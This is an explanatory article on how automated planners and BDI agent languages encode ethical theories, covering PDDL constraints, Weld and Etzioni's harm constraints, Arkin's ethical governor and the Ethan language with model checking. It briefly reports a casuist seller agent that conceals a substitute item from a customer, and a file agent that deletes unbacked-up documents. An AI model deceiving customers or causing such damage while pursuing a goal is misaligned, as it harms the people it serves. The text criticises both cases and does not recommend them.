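# Ethical reasoning in autonomous agents through automated planning and BDI agent languages

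## How planners and BDI agents choose actions, and what ethical theories require of them

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a driverless car and software that keeps a satellite in position without instructions from the ground. Machine ethics studies how to build such agents so that they respect the moral, legal and social norms of the people around them. Some researchers in the field write ethical rules or theories in symbols and have a program apply them each time it chooses what to do. Much of that work builds on automated planners and BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agents. An automated planner takes a description of a situation and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. A BDI agent chooses from a set of plans that a programmer wrote in advance.

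Many machines that run unattended are not autonomous. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, cite the US Defense Science Board's distinction between an automated system, which follows fixed rules with no deviation, and an autonomous one, which can independently compose and select among courses of action. Designers of an automated machine can settle the morally difficult cases before anyone switches it on. They could also keep dangerous machines away from people. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018), in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, point out that industrial robots have long been able to injure someone but work in a closed-off space that only trained staff enter, while machines that shared space with the public, such as pool cleaners, could not hurt anybody. An automated car can injure people, and it drives among pedestrians. If it also composes its own course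 of action, nobody has reviewed that course beforehand, and moral considerations can affect the choice only if the program represents what makes an action right or wrong.

### Planning tasks

*Explaining ethical planning using ASP* (Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, 2020) gives a small example of what a planner works with. ASP stands for answer set programming, the kind of logic programming used in the paper. In the example, an autonomous vehicle must take its passengers from their house to a hospital as fast as possible. It can use a slow side road or a fast highway with a toll, where it has to identify itself. The vehicle receives a fine if it presents its own identity, A, but pays nothing if it presents a false identity, B.

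To hand this to a planner, someone has to write it as a planning task, which has four parts. The first is a set of state variables. Here there are five: `at`, which takes the value house, sideroute, toll, highway or hospital, and `toll_barrier_open`, `has_fine`, `lied` and `took_highway`, each true or false. A state gives every variable one value. The second part is the initial state, with the vehicle at the house and the other four variables false. The third is the goal, which fixes a single variable, `at = hospital`, and leaves the rest open. The fourth is the set of actions: five moves from place to place and two ways of presenting an identity. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the vehicle can perform it, and effects, which list what it changes. Two of the seven look like this:

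```
present_toll_id(B)
  preconditions:  at = toll, toll_barrier_open = false
  effects:        toll_barrier_open = true, lied = true

go(toll, highway)
  preconditions:  at = toll, toll_barrier_open = true
  effects:        at = highway, took_highway = true
```

Applying an action produces a new state, in which the variables named in the effects take their new values and all others keep their old ones. A plan is a sequence of actions that starts in the initial state, respects every precondition on the way and ends in a state that meets the goal. The hospital task has exactly three:

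1. `go(house, sideroute)`, `go(sideroute, hospital)`
2. `go(house, toll)`, `present_toll_id(A)`, `go(toll, highway)`, `go(highway, hospital)`
3. `go(house, toll)`, `present_toll_id(B)`, `go(toll, highway)`, `go(highway, hospital)`

In the third plan, the first action puts the vehicle at the toll with the barrier down, so it cannot yet enter the highway. Presenting B raises the barrier and sets `lied` to true. The two remaining moves bring the vehicle to the hospital. In the final state, `lied` and `took_highway` are true and `has_fine` is false. The vehicle executes these four actions in order, and classical planning assumes that each will have exactly its listed effects and that nothing else will change meanwhile.

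The most basic planning algorithm, forward search, finds such sequences by trial. It lists the actions whose preconditions hold in the current state, applies one, and repeats from the new state. When it gets stuck, it backs up and tries another action. It also remembers the states it has visited so that it doesn't explore them again. The five variables allow 80 conceivable states, of which the vehicle can reach only ten, so search is trivial here. But each further true-or-false variable doubles the number of conceivable states, so planning research is largely about making search more efficient.

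A planner may look for any plan or for the one with the lowest cost. In the simplest case, a plan's cost is its number of actions. The planner then chooses the side road, which takes two actions where each toll plan takes four. The side road is slower, but the task contains no travel times. A modeller can fix this by giving each action its own cost, which the planner adds up. Suppose the cost is time, with each side-road move taking 20 minutes and each action on the toll route taking 5. The side road then takes 40 minutes and both toll plans take 20. The planner has no basis for choosing between the toll plans, because nothing in the task makes setting the variable `lied` worse than setting `toll_barrier_open`.

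Planners read tasks like this one in the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, which keeps the description of a problem separate from the algorithm that solves it. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, describe its two files. A domain file defines the types of object, the relations that can hold between them and the available actions. A task file names the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. The same domain file can therefore serve many tasks, and any planner that accepts PDDL can attempt them. In PDDL the second of the actions above might read:

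```
(:action enter-highway
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (at toll) (barrier-open))
  :effect (and (not (at toll)) (at highway) (took-highway)))
```

Basic PDDL treats "at toll" and "at highway" as independent facts, so an action that moves the agent from the toll to the highway has to delete the first as well as add the second.

General-purpose language models can now produce plans from the same files that planners use. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly generated tasks, compared with 234 for the best classical planner tested. The planners each ran on one processor core and typically took seconds on the tasks they solved, while the language models needed clusters of specialised chips. Language models also do not guarantee that their plans are valid, so the experimenters checked every plan with a separate validation program. They counted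 any valid plan as a success, but ethical planning usually requires more. All three hospital plans are valid, and the difficulty is choosing among them.

### Hard constraints and soft goals

Conditions beyond reaching the goal can narrow the choice of plan. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended PDDL with two kinds of condition. Every valid plan must satisfy a hard constraint (they call it "strong"). A soft goal or soft constraint is one that the user would like a plan to satisfy, with a numeric penalty for violating it. Both kinds can refer to the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through as well as to the last one, using operators such as *always*, *sometime* and *at most once*.

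A hard constraint that "the vehicle never presents a false identity" rules out the third hospital plan. A soft constraint only penalises the plan, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty for lying. Gerevini and Long had ordinary logistics in mind, such as clean trucks and evenly used aeroplanes, but they also mention legal requirements as conditions that a modeller might make hard, because a plan that breaks the law should count as invalid even if it is physically possible.

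For soft goals that concern only the final state, Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, write the value of a plan π as

u(π) = Σ u(p) − c(π),

where the sum runs over the soft goals p that the plan achieves, u(p) is the worth of each, and c(π) is the total cost of the actions. The best plan has the highest u(π). The formula puts everything on one scale, minutes of driving and moral goals alike. Whether a false identity has an exchange rate in minutes is a question for ethics, and someone has to answer it before the planner can start.

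### How a BDI agent chooses

A BDI agent normally does no such search. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) define beliefs as the agent's information about itself, other agents and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. These psychological terms refer to data structures. A belief, for example, is a stored statement such as `at(house)`. BDI agents are appealing partly because engineers can trace a decision afterwards to the information the program had and the goal it was working towards. Dennis and colleagues expect this to help with certifying autonomous systems and investigating accidents. Programmers write BDI agents in specialised languages such as AgentSpeak, Jason, GOAL and Gwendolen.

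The word "plan" has a second meaning in these languages. A BDI plan is a stored recipe, and the agent's collection of recipes is its plan library. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, describe the three components that recipes commonly have: a trigger, meaning the event that makes the recipe relevant; a guard or context, which must hold for the agent to use it; and a body of actions and subgoals. In AgentSpeak's notation, a recipe for the vehicle could be:

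```
+!reach(hospital) : at(house) & highway_open
    <- go(house, toll); !pass_toll; go(toll, highway); go(highway, hospital).
```

The trigger, before the colon, is the agent gaining the goal of reaching the hospital. The guard requires the agent to believe that it is at the house and that the highway is open. The body, after the arrow, includes the subgoal `!pass_toll`, which needs another recipe in the library.

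The agent repeats one loop for as long as it operates. It reads its sensors and updates its beliefs to match, and each change in belief or new goal becomes an event. It then takes one event, collects the recipes whose trigger matches it, and discards those whose guard does not hold. It selects one of the remaining recipes and commits to it, either as a new intention or as part of an existing one. Finally, it executes the next step of one of its intentions. If that step is an action, the vehicle performs it; if it is a subgoal, it becomes a new event.

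Suppose the library has two recipes for `pass_toll`, one presenting identity A and one presenting B, and both guards hold when the vehicle arrives at the toll. By default, Jason chooses the recipe that comes first in the program, so their order would determine whether the vehicle lies. A programmer can replace this default with their own selection function, which is an obvious place to include ethical considerations. Interpreters such as Jason and JACK also let programmers have the agent try another recipe when the first one fails. If the toll machine could not read the vehicle's true identity, the vehicle might then present the false one.

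BDI languages long relied on libraries because generating plans from scratch took too much computation. Matching a trigger and testing a guard takes very little, and an agent in a changing environment has to do it again and again. The drawback is that a basic BDI agent starts on a recipe because the guard holds now, without working out where the later steps will lead. This does the most damage when steps are irreversible, use up something the agent will need later, or have unwanted side effects. The agent also fails at any goal for which its library has no recipes left to try.

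Faster algorithms made planning more practical from the late 1990s, and several BDI systems added a planner. AgentSpeak(PL) uses its planner only when no ordinary recipe works. It translates the agent's beliefs into an initial state and its recipes into actions, runs a classical planner, and turns the result into a new recipe. Other systems use hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones using methods supplied by a person, and so resembles a BDI library with lookahead. Interest in generating plans has continued. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) cites the labour and errors of writing plans by hand as reasons to create them at run time. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) counts 62 works that use machine learning to generate,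 select or improve plans.

A reviewer can read a BDI agent's plan library before the agent goes into service and remove the plan that presents identity B. Machine ethicists call the result an implicitly ethical agent, meaning one that behaves acceptably without making its own moral judgements. Dennis and Slavkovik think this is clearly the better option where it is possible, because the designers can examine the moral choices while they build the agent. Where the setting is too unpredictable or complex for that, they see no alternative to an explicitly ethical agent, which applies moral concepts itself. Plans that a planner generates on the spot fall into this second category, because no reviewer has seen them.

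### What three families of ethical theory need as input

An explicitly ethical agent needs a theory to apply. Normative ethics, the study of how one ought to act, has three main families of theory, which differ in what they evaluate.

Consequentialism evaluates outcomes. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, holds that the right action is the one that brings about the most good for everyone. A planner already computes outcomes, so it has most of what the theory requires. It lacks a ranking of final states, which modellers usually supply by giving numbers to individual facts and adding them up. Jedwabny and colleagues do this for arriving, the fine, the highway and the lie. Before choosing any numbers, a modeller has to make several other decisions. Jedwabny and colleagues list some of them in the paper that accompanies their example: how to determine the consequences, whose welfare counts,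 and whether to compare actual outcomes, expected outcomes or adherence to rules.

Deontology evaluates acts, so it needs a status for each one, such as permitted, forbidden or obligatory, which may depend on the situation. Lying, for example, may be wrong even when it harms nobody and gets a patient to hospital sooner. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, give every action a moral value independent of the values of its effects, and they deliberately allow the two to differ. Jedwabny and colleagues instead prohibit the fact `lied = true`, which works only because the modeller added that variable. No action has `lied`, `has_fine` or `took_highway` among its preconditions, so these three variables don't affect where the vehicle can go and serve only as a record for the moral evaluation.

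Some ethical theories require more than one kind of data. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher, thought that no absolute moral theory was possible and proposed a list of *prima facie* duties, including keeping faith, making amends and not injuring others. Since these duties can conflict, a program that follows Ross needs a way to rank them as well as a list of the acts that breach them. The principle of double effect also requires data about the agent's intentions.

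Virtue ethics evaluates an agent's character by comparing its conduct with what an honest or courageous agent would do. This requires traits, which neither a planning task nor a plan library contains. An outcome or an act can be scored on its own, but a trait shows over many decisions. Dennis and Slavkovik doubt that the theory carries over easily to machines, and ask how it could apply to an agent that can choose its own reward function. However, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically compliant sequential decision making*, include virtue ethics among the frameworks they encode for autonomous systems. Most work on planners and BDI agents has nonetheless kept to outcomes and acts.

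### Judging an action, judging a plan, generating a plan

A designer who has a theory and its data must still decide what the program should apply them to. The narrowest choice is the single action. Jedwabny and colleagues define an action as permitted in a state if no other action possible in that state has better effects. At the toll, the vehicle therefore compares presenting A with presenting B, as it should. At the house, it compares driving to the side road with driving to the toll, and both are permitted if position alone has no moral weight. The vehicle then never compares the side road with the lie, because the two are never options in the same state.

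Lindner and colleagues raise a related difficulty for utilitarian agents. If an agent must justify each step separately, it might not take a step that makes things temporarily worse, even if the step is needed for a much better result later. Judging the whole plan avoids this problem, but the amount of checking required depends on the ethical theory. Under their deontological test, a plan is permissible if none of its actions is intrinsically bad, which a program can check by going through the plan. Their utilitarian test requires the final state to be at least as good as every other state the agent could have reached, so the program must also evaluate those alternatives.

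Both tests start from an existing plan. Generating an acceptable plan is a separate problem, which *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018) addresses for the principle that an agent should do no harm. A planner can produce plans and test them one by one, but a large task may have a vast number of plans that reach the goal and fail the test. The alternative is to build the ethical condition into the task so that the search avoids unacceptable plans from the start, which is possible only if the planning language can express the condition. The search may also find no acceptable plan. If the vehicle may not lie, incur a fine or use the side road, all three plans are ruled out, and the passengers stay at home unless someone has decided which rule to relax first.

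## Early harm constraints and moral agent designs, 1994 to 2012

Weld and Etzioni (1994) made an early attempt to build a harm condition into a planner's search. Their title, *The First Law of Robotics*, refers to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. This rule takes priority over the duty to obey orders. Weld and Etzioni describe two agents that do damage while obeying orders. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves the steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent, told to bring disk use below 90%, deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

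Both agents achieved their goals. A planner given only a goal treats a plan that leaves a highway blocked as no worse than one that leaves it clear. Scoring every state for harm would fix this, but the planner would then have to find the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan. Weld and Etzioni also thought that having the agent prove each action harmless in a general temporal logic would take far too long. They instead limited designers to two kinds of harm constraint that a planner can check with little computation. They kept the usual assumptions of classical planning, including complete knowledge of the initial state.

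### Do not disturb, and restore

The constraint `dont-disturb(C)` forbids the agent to make condition C false. One example from the paper protects files:

```
dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )
```

The letter f stands for any file and ∨ means "or", so every file must either be on a backup tape or still exist. Let W₀ be the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the j-th action of a plan with n actions. The plan satisfies the constraint if, for every instance of C (here, every f) and every j from 1 to n,

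if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ.

The planner enforces this while it is building the plan. Before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. Deleting `paper.tex`, for instance, breaks the constraint above if the file is not on tape. Unless the answer is "never", the planner must make one of four repairs:

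1. *Disavow.* If the effect was already true in the initial state, the planner may add the action as it is.
2. *Confront.* If the action has the effect only in certain circumstances, the planner adds a subgoal of preventing those circumstances.
3. *Evade.* The planner adds a subgoal that keeps the constraint true in some other way.
4. *Refuse.* The planner drops the action and looks for another.

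The planner cannot disavow the deletion, because `paper.tex` exists at the start. It cannot confront it either, because deleting a file always removes it. It can evade it by copying the file to tape first, or refuse the deletion and free disk space some other way. If there is no safe way, the agent must disobey the user.

A single check takes time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Total search time is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer branches to explore, which may speed up the planner, but the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never stop.

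Some conditions need to hold only when the agent has finished. For these, Weld and Etzioni introduced `restore(C)`, which requires that if C holds in W₀, it must hold again in the final state, unless the goal itself requires C to be false. Under `restore(compressed(f))`, an agent may uncompress old mail files to search them, provided it compresses them again afterwards. The user's orders take priority over these constraints, so the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring tidiness. It then adds a clean-up goal for each mess the plan makes and extends the plan to achieve as many of these goals as it can. Cleaning up can itself make a mess, as when wiping a counter drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner applies the same check to the clean-up actions.

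The algorithm is less strict than the definition. When it cannot achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next. Because it chooses an action before checking for tidiness, it may choose one that makes a permanent mess even when a clean alternative exists. Reconsidering that choice could mean searching through every way of achieving the original goal. Weld and Etzioni report, without giving measurements, that the problem did not arise in the cases they investigated. They suggest that this is because most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible.

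### Harms that the constraints let through

`dont-disturb` constraints exempt harm that already exists at the start. If a constraint protects a user's files from other readers and one file is already readable, the agent need not protect it. Because of this exemption, an agent that does nothing satisfies every `dont-disturb` constraint, so any set of them is consistent. For ordinary constraints, which require a condition to hold over some period, no algorithm can decide in general whether a set is consistent.

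The definition also leaves out anything that did not exist in W₀, so if a colleague saves a document after the agent has started work, the agent may delete it. The paper assumes that nobody else is changing anything, which rules this case out, but on a shared computer it would happen all the time. Lindner and colleagues later used a different baseline, comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had left out some of its actions.

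A `restore` constraint tolerates any harm the agent undoes by the end, including a highway that stays blocked throughout the repair. Neither constraint deals well with resources the agent has to use up. Weld and Etzioni point out that an omelette requires some broken eggs and that the question is how many. An agent required to use as few as possible might need to compare every plan.

Both constraints also leave out the second half of Asimov's law, on harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni consider extending the constraints to other people's actions, so that the agent would try to stop anyone from breaking them, but they see several problems. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might tidy up while someone is still working. It might also neglect useful work to watch for dangers it could prevent.

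### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009, with funding from the US Army, Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype "ethical governor" for military robots. It checks actions proposed by the robot's control software before the hardware carries them out, and it can block lethal force. The group named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

When the controller proposes an attack, the governor first turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. It blocks the attack if any prohibition is violated, or if no rule positively requires force. Otherwise, it searches for the combination of weapon and release position that would neutralise the target with the least expected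 collateral damage. A table sets how much damage is acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity. If the governor blocks an attack, the robot continues its mission, and the planning software receives a list of the violated constraints so that it or a human commander can find an alternative.

The group tested the prototype on a simulated unmanned aircraft whose controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and an occupied taxi. The governor found a weapon release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It permitted the attack because the damage was within the limit for that target.

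The weapon data and damage limits in these tests were hypothetical. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) doubts that any known governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether an attack is proportionate. The governor also depends on the robot identifying its targets correctly, which the designers call a major assumption. Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that he had received little feedback from the US Defense Department and did not know whether it would use the design. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) argued that robots caring for children and elderly people also need enforced moral standards.

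### Why a constraint should be hard

In *Ethical protocols design* (2007), Turilli gives a reason to prefer strict limits over letting a robot break a rule for a penalty. He considers organisations such as hospitals and banks, where ethical principles bind the staff but not the programs that handle the same sensitive data. A person can act against a principle and face the consequences. For a program, Turilli makes the principle a precondition of the operation, so the program cannot perform the operation unless the principle is satisfied.

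He illustrates this with a camera phone, judging whether a design respects privacy by asking whose state taking a picture depends on. In an ordinary phone, it depends on the phone and its user. A second design adds a loud shutter sound, which makes no difference because the person in the picture still has no control. In a third design, the phone first contacts a device that this person carries, and saves the picture only if that device is set to allow it. Taking a picture now depends on the person in it too, so the phone cannot do it without permission.

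In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues put Turilli's argument in terms of punishment, which he does not mention. People may disregard a rule and face the threat of punishment, but such threats do not affect a machine, so the rule has to prevent the action beforehand. They cite Arkin's governor as an example of this approach.

The argument gives a good reason to put the rule inside the program, but it doesn't show that the rule must be absolute. A designer could instead attach a high cost to breaking the rule, and a planner that minimises cost would avoid doing so without any fear of punishment. The case for a hard constraint therefore depends on the view that no benefit could justify breaking the rule.

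A hard constraint also gives no guidance when every option violates it. Dennis and Slavkovik describe an autonomous car whose brakes fail in a tunnel with road workers ahead. It can hit the wall and possibly kill its passenger, or carry straight on and kill the workers. A filter that forbids killing rejects both options and cannot rank them. Arkin's governor avoids this difficulty because its designers treat holding fire as always acceptable. The car has no such option, because doing nothing means hitting the workers. Nallur adds that designers must choose the rules in advance, so a governor may handle unforeseen situations badly.

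### Early ethical BDI agents

Meanwhile, a few researchers were putting ethics into BDI agents. One group began with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In *Deontic Logic and Computer-Supported Computer Ethics*, van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2002) proposed DEAL, a model that combines deontic logic with logics of knowledge and action, and indicated how information systems might implement it. The combination suits privacy rules such as "The hospital ought to see to it that the employer does not know the diagnosis", which involves an obligation, an action and a state of knowledge.

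Vincent Wiegel then worked with both of them to apply DEAL to BDI agents. Turilli describes the approach as treating a piece of information as an agent that protects its own integrity and regulates who receives it. Wiegel's Delft dissertation was *SophoLab: Experimental Computational Philosophy* (2007). A logic such as DEAL can express that an agent has two obligations, but if they conflict, the agent also needs a ranking to choose between them.

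The casuist BDI agent of Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee (2009) uses casuistry, which means judging a new moral problem by comparing it with past cases instead of applying general rules. The agent searches its memory for a case that resembles its present situation, beliefs, desires and intentions. If it finds one in which its action was ethical, it repeats the action. Otherwise it chooses an action that serves its goals. Afterwards it collects feedback from the people affected, calculates an ethical score, and stores the result as a new case.

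In Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee's example, an artificial seller wants to increase its income. A customer asks for an item that it does not have, so it sells a similar one and conceals the difference. The customer reports average pleasure (0.6) of average duration (0.6), and high displeasure (0.8) of low duration (0.4). The score is pleasure times duration minus displeasure times duration:

0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.04

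On their scale, anything below 0.2 is "full unethical", so the seller avoids concealment in similar situations from then on.

The seller learned this only by deceiving a customer. The scale is also hard to defend, because if the customer had reported the same pleasure and no displeasure, the score would have been 0.36, which still counts as "unethical". Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee call their system "preliminary and imperfect", and illustrate it with this one calculation instead of a trial. They also list the agent's responsibility and whether it acted voluntarily as factors, but leave both out of the calculation.

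### No least bad option, and little proof

None of these designs could choose the least bad option when every option broke a rule. Arkin's governor came closest, because it minimised expected casualties, but it compared only attacks that broke no prohibition. If the casuist agent had a record of an action being unethical, it picked another that served its goals, but nothing ensured that the new action was better.

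There was also little proof that the programs would behave as intended. Weld and Etzioni could argue that their planner produces only safe plans because it checks every action before adding it, but this assumes the agent has complete information about a world that nobody else changes. The evidence for Arkin's governor came from simulated scenarios. Dennis and Slavkovik point out that the governor's conclusions cannot be assumed correct, because its reasoning has no basis in a formal logic. Other researchers later wrote governors as BDI programs, partly so that software could check their decisions exhaustively. The casuist agent would be harder to verify, since each new case can change what it does next.

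## Choosing the least unethical plan in a BDI language, 2013 to 2018

In 2013, Dennis and colleagues presented Ethan, a BDI language for agents that may have to choose among options that are all wrong in some way. Their test case was an unmanned aircraft in civilian airspace. Human pilots follow the Rules of the Air, but people expect them to break those rules to save a life. The team wanted an aircraft's program to do the same, and wanted its choices to be checkable before a regulator certified it.

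Arkin's governor blocks any attack that violates a prohibition, whereas an Ethan agent may violate a rule only if it has no plan left to try that is more ethical. The team calls these soft constraints ethical concerns.

### Concerns, contexts and ranks

The designers start with concerns that apply in any situation, which moral philosophers call formal. The 2013 paper lists four, from the most serious to the least: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage self (here, the aircraft), and do not damage property. A formal concern doesn't tell the agent which actions would breach it. Moving ten metres to the left could injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground and be harmless in the air. The agent therefore works with substantive concerns, which name a particular outcome in a particular context. The program stores each one as an entry

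E(c, φ, i),

where c is the context, φ is an outcome that would breach the concern in that context, and i is the rank, a whole number from 1 upwards. A higher rank means a worse breach. Each context is a phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing, and the entries for one context form its ethical policy. In simplified notation, the policy for an aircraft lining up for take-off is:

```
E(lineup, damage_own_aircraft,   1)
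E(lineup, hit_airport_hardware,  2)
E(lineup, hit_people,            3)
E(lineup, hit_manned_aircraft,   4)
```

People write the policy, and the agent cannot change it.

### Comparing two plans

Each emergency plan comes with a list of the concerns it might violate. Let nₖ(p) be the number of concerns of rank k on the list for plan p. To compare plans p and q, the agent starts at the highest rank and works down until it reaches a rank k where nₖ(p) and nₖ(q) differ. The plan with the smaller number at that rank is the more ethical one. If the numbers agree at every rank, the two plans are equally ethical. (The formal definition printed in 2013 has a slip: it compares a plan's gravest violation with the violations of the same plan. The surrounding text and the examples make the intended rule clear.)

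This is a lexicographic order, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. No number of minor violations can outweigh a more serious one, so a landing that violates concerns of ranks 3, 2 and 1 is better than a landing that violates a single concern of rank 5. A program that added up the ranks would get 6 for the first landing and 5 for the second, and choose the second. To reproduce Ethan's order by addition, a designer would need weights spaced much further apart.

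Dennis's 2021 slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, describe the order slightly differently. The agent sets aside the concerns that both plans violate and compares the worst remaining violation in each plan. If those are equally bad, it prefers the plan that violates fewer concerns. The two versions usually agree, but they can differ. Suppose each plan violates a different concern of rank 4, and the first also violates one of rank 3 while the second also violates three of rank 1. The 2013 order favours the second plan because it violates nothing at rank 3, while the version in the slides favours the first because it violates fewer concerns.

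### When the plan library runs out

Ethan extends an existing BDI language, Gwendolen. The agent begins with an ordinary plan library, which the team assumed to be ethical because earlier verification had shown that it follows the Rules of the Air. The new parts of the reasoning cycle matter when the library has no suitable recipe or when a recipe has failed:

1. The agent collects the recipes that apply to its current goal and removes any that it has already tried for that goal.
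2. If any are left, it selects the most ethical one and starts to carry it out.
3. If none are left, it sends an external planner the goal and a list of the concerns that matter in the current context.
4. The planner returns new recipes, each annotated with the concerns it risks violating. The agent adds them to its library and selects the most ethical.

Without the record of past attempts, an agent could keep repeating a recipe that doesn't work, since the guard may still hold after the recipe has failed.

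The planner receives the concerns but not their ranks. Dennis and colleagues considered sending it the whole policy and letting it return the single best plan, but they preferred to keep the aircraft's policy private from the planner. As a result, the planner cannot search for the plan that the policy would rank highest, and the agent can choose only the least unethical of the plans it receives.

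### Three emergencies

The team based its test scenarios on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In the first scenario, the aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed into the area on the right. The recipes for continuing with the take-off have guards requiring that all is well, so none of them applies any longer, and the agent calls the planner. In the second scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. The planner returns these options:

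| Emergency | Plan | Ranks of the concerns at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Turn left off the runway | 2 (airport hardware), 1 (own aircraft) |
| Brake failure | Turn right off the runway | 3 (people), 1 (own aircraft) |
| Brake failure | Continue straight on | 4 (manned aircraft) |
| Low fuel | Land in a field with power lines | 4 (critical infrastructure), 3 (objects on the ground), 2 (500-foot rule), 1 (own aircraft) |
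| Low fuel | Land in a field with people | 5 (people), 2 (500-foot rule) |
| Low fuel | Land on an empty public road | 4 (critical infrastructure), 2 (500-foot rule) |

On the runway, going straight on is the only plan with a violation of rank 4, so it is eliminated first, even though it violates fewer concerns than the others. Turning right is worse than turning left at rank 3, so the aircraft turns left. In the low-fuel case, landing in the field with people is eliminated at rank 5. The other two plans tie at rank 4, but landing in the field with power lines also has a violation of rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

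The third scenario shows what happens when plans fail. An aircraft approaches head-on, and the agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The library has no other plan, so the planner supplies three: turn left (a violation of rank 2), make an emergency landing (ranks 4, 3 and 2), or return to base (rank 4). The agent turns left, but the intruder matches the turn. The agent then successfully returns to base.

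These three scenarios are a weak test of the strict priorities in Ethan's order, because adding up the ranks would have led to the same choice at every step. None of them requires the agent to accept many lesser harms to avoid one graver harm, the kind of choice on which people are most likely to disagree with a lexicographic order.

### Model checking an agent program

Running a scenario shows what the agent does in one sequence of events, while model checking covers every possible sequence. A program called a model checker starts the agent in its initial state and explores each possibility wherever more than one thing could happen next, such as a plan succeeding or failing. It checks whether a stated property holds in every resulting run, and if not, it finds a run in which the property fails. It can finish only if the number of different states is finite.

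Many model checkers work on a simplified model of the program, written by an engineer. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF, which runs the agent program itself on a modified Java virtual machine that can back up and try another branch. This is slower, but it avoids errors in translating the program into a model. Engineers write the properties to be checked in a temporal logic with additional operators for beliefs and goals. Here □ means "at all future moments" and B means "the agent believes". A conventional safety property is □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues instead checked □B¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. Because this property concerns only the agent's beliefs, they didn't need to model the physical world and could have the checker supply every combination of information that the agent might receive. This provides a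 guarantee about the agent's decisions but not about their effects.

For Ethan, the team checked the intruder scenario, letting the other aircraft appear or disappear at any moment so that the plans could succeed or fail in any order. They verified four properties:

- If the agent selects a plan that breaks the rule to turn right, every other untried plan violates at least one of the scenario's four concerns.
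- If it selects a plan that breaks the 500-foot rule, every other untried plan breaks that rule or risks hitting an aircraft or objects on the ground.
- If it selects a plan that risks hitting objects on the ground, every other untried plan risks hitting either such objects or an aircraft.
- If it selects a plan that risks hitting an aircraft, so does every other untried plan.

Each check took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer and explored 54 states. However, an agent could satisfy all four properties and still choose the wrong plan. For example, if the left turn has failed, a faulty agent might make an emergency landing when it should return to base. All four properties would still hold because both plans risk hitting an aircraft, even though the landing has two further violations. Dennis and colleagues write that more properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always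 takes the most ethical option.

They also had to add beliefs to the agent, such as which plans it had tried, only so the checker could refer to them. They considered this undesirable because extra beliefs could affect how the program runs. They left open whether the method would scale to larger problems.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, made the checks more general, so that the result did not depend on a few plans written for one scenario. As Dennis and Slavkovik explain, the team replaced the emergency planner with a component that generated plans at random and annotated each with some combination of violations. The model checker went through all the combinations and showed that the agent selected a plan only if all the others violated something more serious.

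In another check, the team kept the plans and their consequences fixed but varied which plans were available. They found that the aircraft landed on a public road only when there was no empty field. Dennis and Fisher (2024) explain in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that generating all combinations of violations tests whether the program follows its policy, while checking when the aircraft lands on a road tests whether the policy produces the behaviour people want.

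A mistake in the 2013 paper shows why both are necessary. One of its code listings ranks the runway concerns in reverse, with damage to the aircraft itself at 4 and a collision with a manned aircraft at 1. An agent that applied the stated order to those numbers would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. A check of the plan order would find no error, because the agent would be following its policy.

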